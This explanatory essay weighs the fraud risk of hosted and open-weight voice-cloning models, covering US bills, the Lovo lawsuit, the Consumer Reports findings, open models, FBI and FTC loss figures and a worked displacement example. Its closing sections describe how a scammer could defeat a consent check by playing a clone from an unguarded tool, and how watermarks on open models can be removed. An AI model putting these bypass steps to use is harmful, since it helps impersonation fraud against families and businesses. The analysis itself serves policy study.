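In Congress, the AI Fraud Accountability Act would also target the impersonator. Senators from both parties introduced it in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*. The bill would make using a digital impersonation to defraud someone a crime punishable by up to three years in prison, even if the offender is abroad. The FTC could also enforce the ban. The bill would give toolmakers no new duty to verify consent, but a federal working group would publish best practices and update them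 every year. The NO FAKES Act would go further by creating a federal right for people to control the use of their voice and likeness. Its 2025 version would have made companies liable for products designed primarily to produce unauthorized replicas, a limit similar to the one in Tennessee's law.

Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued the voice cloning company Lovo in 2024, alleging that it had obtained their recordings under false pretenses and sold synthetic versions of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the trademark claims and some of the copyright claims but let the actors pursue claims for breach of contract and under New York's publicity and consumer protection laws. Because the actors allege that Lovo itself made and sold the clones, the case may not settle whether a company is liable when a customer clones someone else's voice.

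## What the study implies for open and closed voice models

Consumer Reports tested only hosted services, but its results also bear on open-weight voice models, which anyone can download and run. Most of the hosted services fell well short of verifying consent, refusing scam scripts and keeping records of their customers. Open-weight models therefore look less dangerous by comparison than they would if hosted services did all three.

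### The case that open models add little

The argument depends on marginal risk, the harm a tool adds beyond what people could already do with the other tools available. It has four steps:

1. In early 2025, anyone could clone a private person's voice from public audio with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT or Lovo just by claiming the right to do so.
2. All four companies ran their models on computers they controlled, so being closed is not itself a safeguard. It only gives a company the chance to add one.
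3. A scammer who wanted a clip of somebody's grandson could get it from these services, and an open-weight model would have added little.
4. An open-weight model therefore adds less risk than a comparison with a well-guarded service suggests.

The reasoning holds for the case Consumer Reports tested, a single clone of someone who isn't famous. It is weaker for public figures, because ElevenLabs blocked every attempt to imitate American and British politicians in the 2024 election test, whereas anyone who downloads a model can remove such a block. It is also weaker for large criminal operations, because a group that runs its own copy of a model has no account that a company could close.

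Speechify could make the same argument in reverse, claiming that its missing check did little harm because scammers could have downloaded a model instead. If two tools do the same job equally well, removing either one alone changes nothing, so each has a marginal risk of zero. But removing both would stop everyone who depends on them. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide for a developer who can't affect what other tools do, but a poor one for a regulator who could change several at once.

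### What only a host can do

The main reply is that a hosted service can improve by adding checks, keeping records and banning users, while a developer can't recall a model after releasing it. Speechify made such an improvement in September 2026, when it ended unverified cloning for all its API customers on a single day.

According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, the company released a model on August 25, 2025 that could produce up to 90 minutes of speech with four speakers. Eleven days later it removed the text-to-speech code because it found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". The company gave no details of the misuse.

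Someone had uploaded a copy of the larger version the day before the removal, according to *vibevoice-models*, a set of copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Volunteers also maintained their own version of the deleted code. More than a year later, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) still used the larger version as a benchmark for a new model in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*. Microsoft's page still links to the weights of a smaller version.

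VibeVoice came with a watermark, an audible notice that the speech was AI-generated, and request logging to spot abuse. The people who maintain the copies say all three are "baked into the released weights", but the logging can't be, because a file of weights can't record who uses it. Logging needs software around the model, and people who run their own copy decide what that software does.

The reply also has a weakness, because it describes powers a company may never use. In early 2025, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo could have collected payment details but asked for only a name and an email address. Senator Hassan asked ElevenLabs for its number of bans, which the company doesn't appear to have published. Still, an unused power has some value if outsiders can push the company to use it.

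This is close to Gedye's own view. She told Thomas Claburn of The Register in March 2025 that open-source voice cloning software complicates matters, but that trying to get American companies to protect consumers better was still worthwhile. Her position holds even if checks only make some scammers give up or help investigators trace more of those who continue.

Hosting also has a privacy drawback, because the company receives every user's recordings. Some of the six companies in the study reserved the right to train on these recordings or share them. A person who runs a model on their own computer can keep the voice sample there.

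### Open-weight models in 2025 and 2026

The importance of open models depends partly on their quality. In 2025, the San Francisco company Zyphra released Zonos-v0.1 under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use. Zyphra judged that the model matched or exceeded the leading proprietary services in quality, though it admitted that audio quality is hard to measure.

Resemble AI, one of the two companies in the Consumer Reports study that had a consent check, has also released an open-weight cloning model called Chatterbox. It needs five seconds of audio, and its license lets anyone modify it. In 2025, Resemble AI's hosted product required new customers to record their first sample live. Chatterbox accepts an existing audio file, and Resemble AI tells users to choose a voice they have permission to use but doesn't make them tick a box to confirm that they have it.

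Chatterbox watermarks its output with faint tones at frequencies near those of louder ones, where the ear doesn't notice them. Resemble AI states that removing the watermark is against the intended use, but users have the code and can change it.

In March 2026, the French company Mistral AI took an approach between open and closed release. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes a model that can clone a voice from three seconds of audio. Mistral released the weights for noncommercial use but withheld the encoder, which converts a voice sample into a form the model can use. According to vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide from the makers of software for running AI models, trying to clone a voice with the public version produces an error message. Users get 20 preset voices, and Mistral AI's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* directs anyone who wants a custom voice to the company's hosted studio. Mistral therefore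 controls cloning much as it would with a hosted model, although a skilled outsider might be able to train a replacement encoder.

The most recent of these models, Zyphra's ZONOS3-Mini, appeared in November 2026. It is small enough to generate speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone or a MacBook Air, and Zyphra also offers a version that runs in a web browser. According to The Decoder's *Chatterbox is a free open-source voice cloning model with emotional tone control*, Chatterbox needs 5 to 6 GB of video memory, which many gaming PCs have.

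| Model | Voice sample | Comparison with ElevenLabs | Hardware | Can the public version clone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterbox | 5 seconds | 63.75% of evaluators preferred Chatterbox | 5–6 GB of video memory | Yes |
| Voxtral TTS | 3 seconds | Evaluators preferred Voxtral 68.4% of the time | One graphics card with 16 GB | No |
| ZONOS3-Mini | 1–60 seconds in training | Similarity score of 83.1, against 82.9 | Phone or laptop | Yes |

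All three comparisons come from the developers, and none measures whether a clone would fool a relative. Resemble AI's evaluators chose the speech that sounded more natural and higher in quality. Mistral compared its model with Flash v2.5, which ElevenLabs built for speed, and tested the cloning feature that the public version of Mistral's model lacks.

The ZONOS3-Mini score comes closest to measuring likeness. It is the cosine similarity between the voice vectors of the sample and the clone, multiplied by 100, on clean recordings in four languages. But Clark and colleagues trained the model partly on scores from the same software they used to test it, which favors their model. ElevenLabs also made fewer mistakes with the words, with an error rate of 3.0% on samples from everyday recordings, compared with 5.0% for ZONOS3-Mini.

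Even with these caveats, the best open models seem close enough to the commercial services that poor quality would not stop a determined scammer from switching. Having to install and run the software may deter more people, but both are getting easier too. Even live voice cloning takes little skill or money, according to the NCC Group study that Senator Hassan cited. Some open models need no installation, because their developers host them. Zyphra put the larger ZONOS2 on its cloud service and made it free for a promotional period.

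### Which tools scammers use

In his Senate testimony, Brookman said that the culprits in the vast majority of the cases he described used commercially available tools, many of them free or very cheap. He gave no count, and he was discussing AI deception in general, including fake reviews and pornographic images. According to *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a classification of the risks of synthetic voices, people widely use ElevenLabs and Resemble AI for high-quality cloning even though open models have reached a similar standard. That applies to users in general, and scammers may differ.

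The 2024 robocall in Joe Biden's voice is the clearest case in which investigators identified the tool, which was ElevenLabs, a hosted service. But the call was unusually easy to trace because it was a recorded message sent to thousands of people, so analysts had copies to examine. A grandparent scam, by contrast, is usually one live call that nobody records.

Senator Hassan's letters, which the Joint Economic Committee published, list several frauds involving cloned voices. A manager at a British energy company wired more than $240,000 in 2019 after hearing what sounded like his boss, and a Hong Kong bank manager authorized $35 million in transfers in 2020. In 2025, a New York man received a prison sentence for his part in a scheme that took about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. The letters don't name the tool used in any of these cases. The two earliest cases show that criminals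 could clone voices years before the products in the Consumer Reports study became cheap and popular.

Traced cases probably overstate how often scammers use hosted services. A company that hosts a voice model may have account records, a watermark or a detection tool that links a clip to its product, while someone running an open model can avoid all of these. The known cases show that some scammers use hosted services, but can't establish what proportion do.

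### What the loss figures include

People reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC (2026). These scams arrived by text, email and social media as well as by phone, and many did not involve AI. In later testimony, the FTC put losses from all reported fraud at $15.9 billion.

The FBI's figures for 2025 are more relevant because the bureau counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* puts total losses at $20.877 billion. About 4% of that, $893 million, came from 22,364 complaints that referred to AI. However, KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) explains that the FBI's description of AI-related scams covers fake profiles, identity documents and videos as well as voice clones. Investment scams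 made up $632 million of the AI losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

The figure closest to voice cloning covers "distress scams", in which the caller poses as a family member in trouble. SecureWorld's *FBI* reports losses of just over $5 million. That figure leaves out scams that clone the voices of executives and officials, and the FBI warned that its AI totals could be too low. Neither the FTC's nor the FBI's figures isolate voice cloning, so they can't measure how much harm hosted or open models cause.

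### A worked example of displacement

If hosted services tighten their checks, some misusers will give up and others will move to tools that don't block them. This movement is called displacement. The simple calculation below uses invented numbers to show how much it matters.

Suppose 100 people misuse voice cloning, 60 with hosted services and 40 with open tools. Every hosted service then adds checks that stop 80% of the 60, or 48 people. Half of those 48 switch to open tools and the other 24 give up, so misuse falls by 24%.

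In general, if h is the share of misusers on hosted services, c is the share of those that the checks stop, and d is the share of stopped misusers who switch, then:

fall in misuse = h × c × (1 − d) = 0.6 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.24

The result changes steadily with displacement:

| Stopped misusers who switch to open tools | Fall in misuse |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| 25% | 36% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 75% | 12% |
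| All | 0% |

In the original example, 76 people still misuse the technology after the checks, and 64 of them use open tools. The share using open tools has risen from 40% to 84%, even though total misuse has fallen. Data showing that most scammers use open models would therefore not prove that checks on hosted services had failed.

The same numbers show that the marginal risk of open models depends on how well hosted services block misuse. Suppose open tools don't exist and all 100 people try hosted services. If those services have no checks, all 100 succeed, so making open tools available adds nothing. If the checks stop 80%, only 20 succeed, and making open tools available raises that to 76.

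The Consumer Reports results support a low estimate of the risk from open models only while hosted services have weak safeguards. Each company that adopts the recommendations makes open models matter more. In the example, the recommendations still reduce misuse from 100 to 76, but their adoption could soon make an assessment of open models from early 2025 out of date.

The example makes some generous assumptions. It assumes that all the hosted services act together. If only one did, its misusers could switch to a rival, and displacement might be close to total. The example also treats every misuser as equally harmful. In 2024, police in Maryland arrested a former high school athletic director for allegedly using cloning software to make the principal seem to make racist remarks. Someone with a single grudge might give up at the first obstacle, while a gang that makes its living from fraud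 has good reason to learn another tool. Checks might then prevent a larger share of incidents than of losses. Some of those who give up cloning could also go back to imitating the grandson themselves.

The effect would be hard to see in national statistics. A 24% fall in the FBI's figure for distress scams would be about $1.2 million, out of a total of nearly $21 billion.

### How one unguarded tool weakens other checks

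Displacement moves scammers away from a guarded service. An unguarded tool can also help them get into one, as both 2024 tests showed.

In a typical check, the speaker records a phrase and transcription software confirms the words. A stricter check also compares the recording with the voice sample to confirm that both come from the same person. To defeat both, a scammer gives the unguarded tool a public clip of the target, types in the phrase and plays the result to the guarded service. The words match because the tool can read any text, and the voice matches if the clone is good enough.

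Measurements by Clark and colleagues suggest that it is hard to keep clones out by comparing voices. On clean recordings in 35 languages, two real clips of the same person had an average similarity of 70.7. ZONOS3-Mini's clones averaged 83.4 when compared with the clip they were made from, because the model copies that clip, whereas people sound a little different each time they speak. A service that set its threshold low enough to accept most genuine speakers would probably accept most of these clones too. On everyday recordings, the real clips scored only slightly higher than the clones, 79.3 to 77.3.

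A phrase that expires quickly doesn't solve this, because ZONOS3-Mini starts producing speech in less than a second on a phone. A service would need to detect generated consent recordings. Watermarks could help, since a company could check consent recordings for the marks that Resemble AI and others add, and reject any that contain them. That would catch scammers who used an unguarded hosted service, provided the service watermarked its audio and shared a detector, but people running an open model could remove the watermark first.
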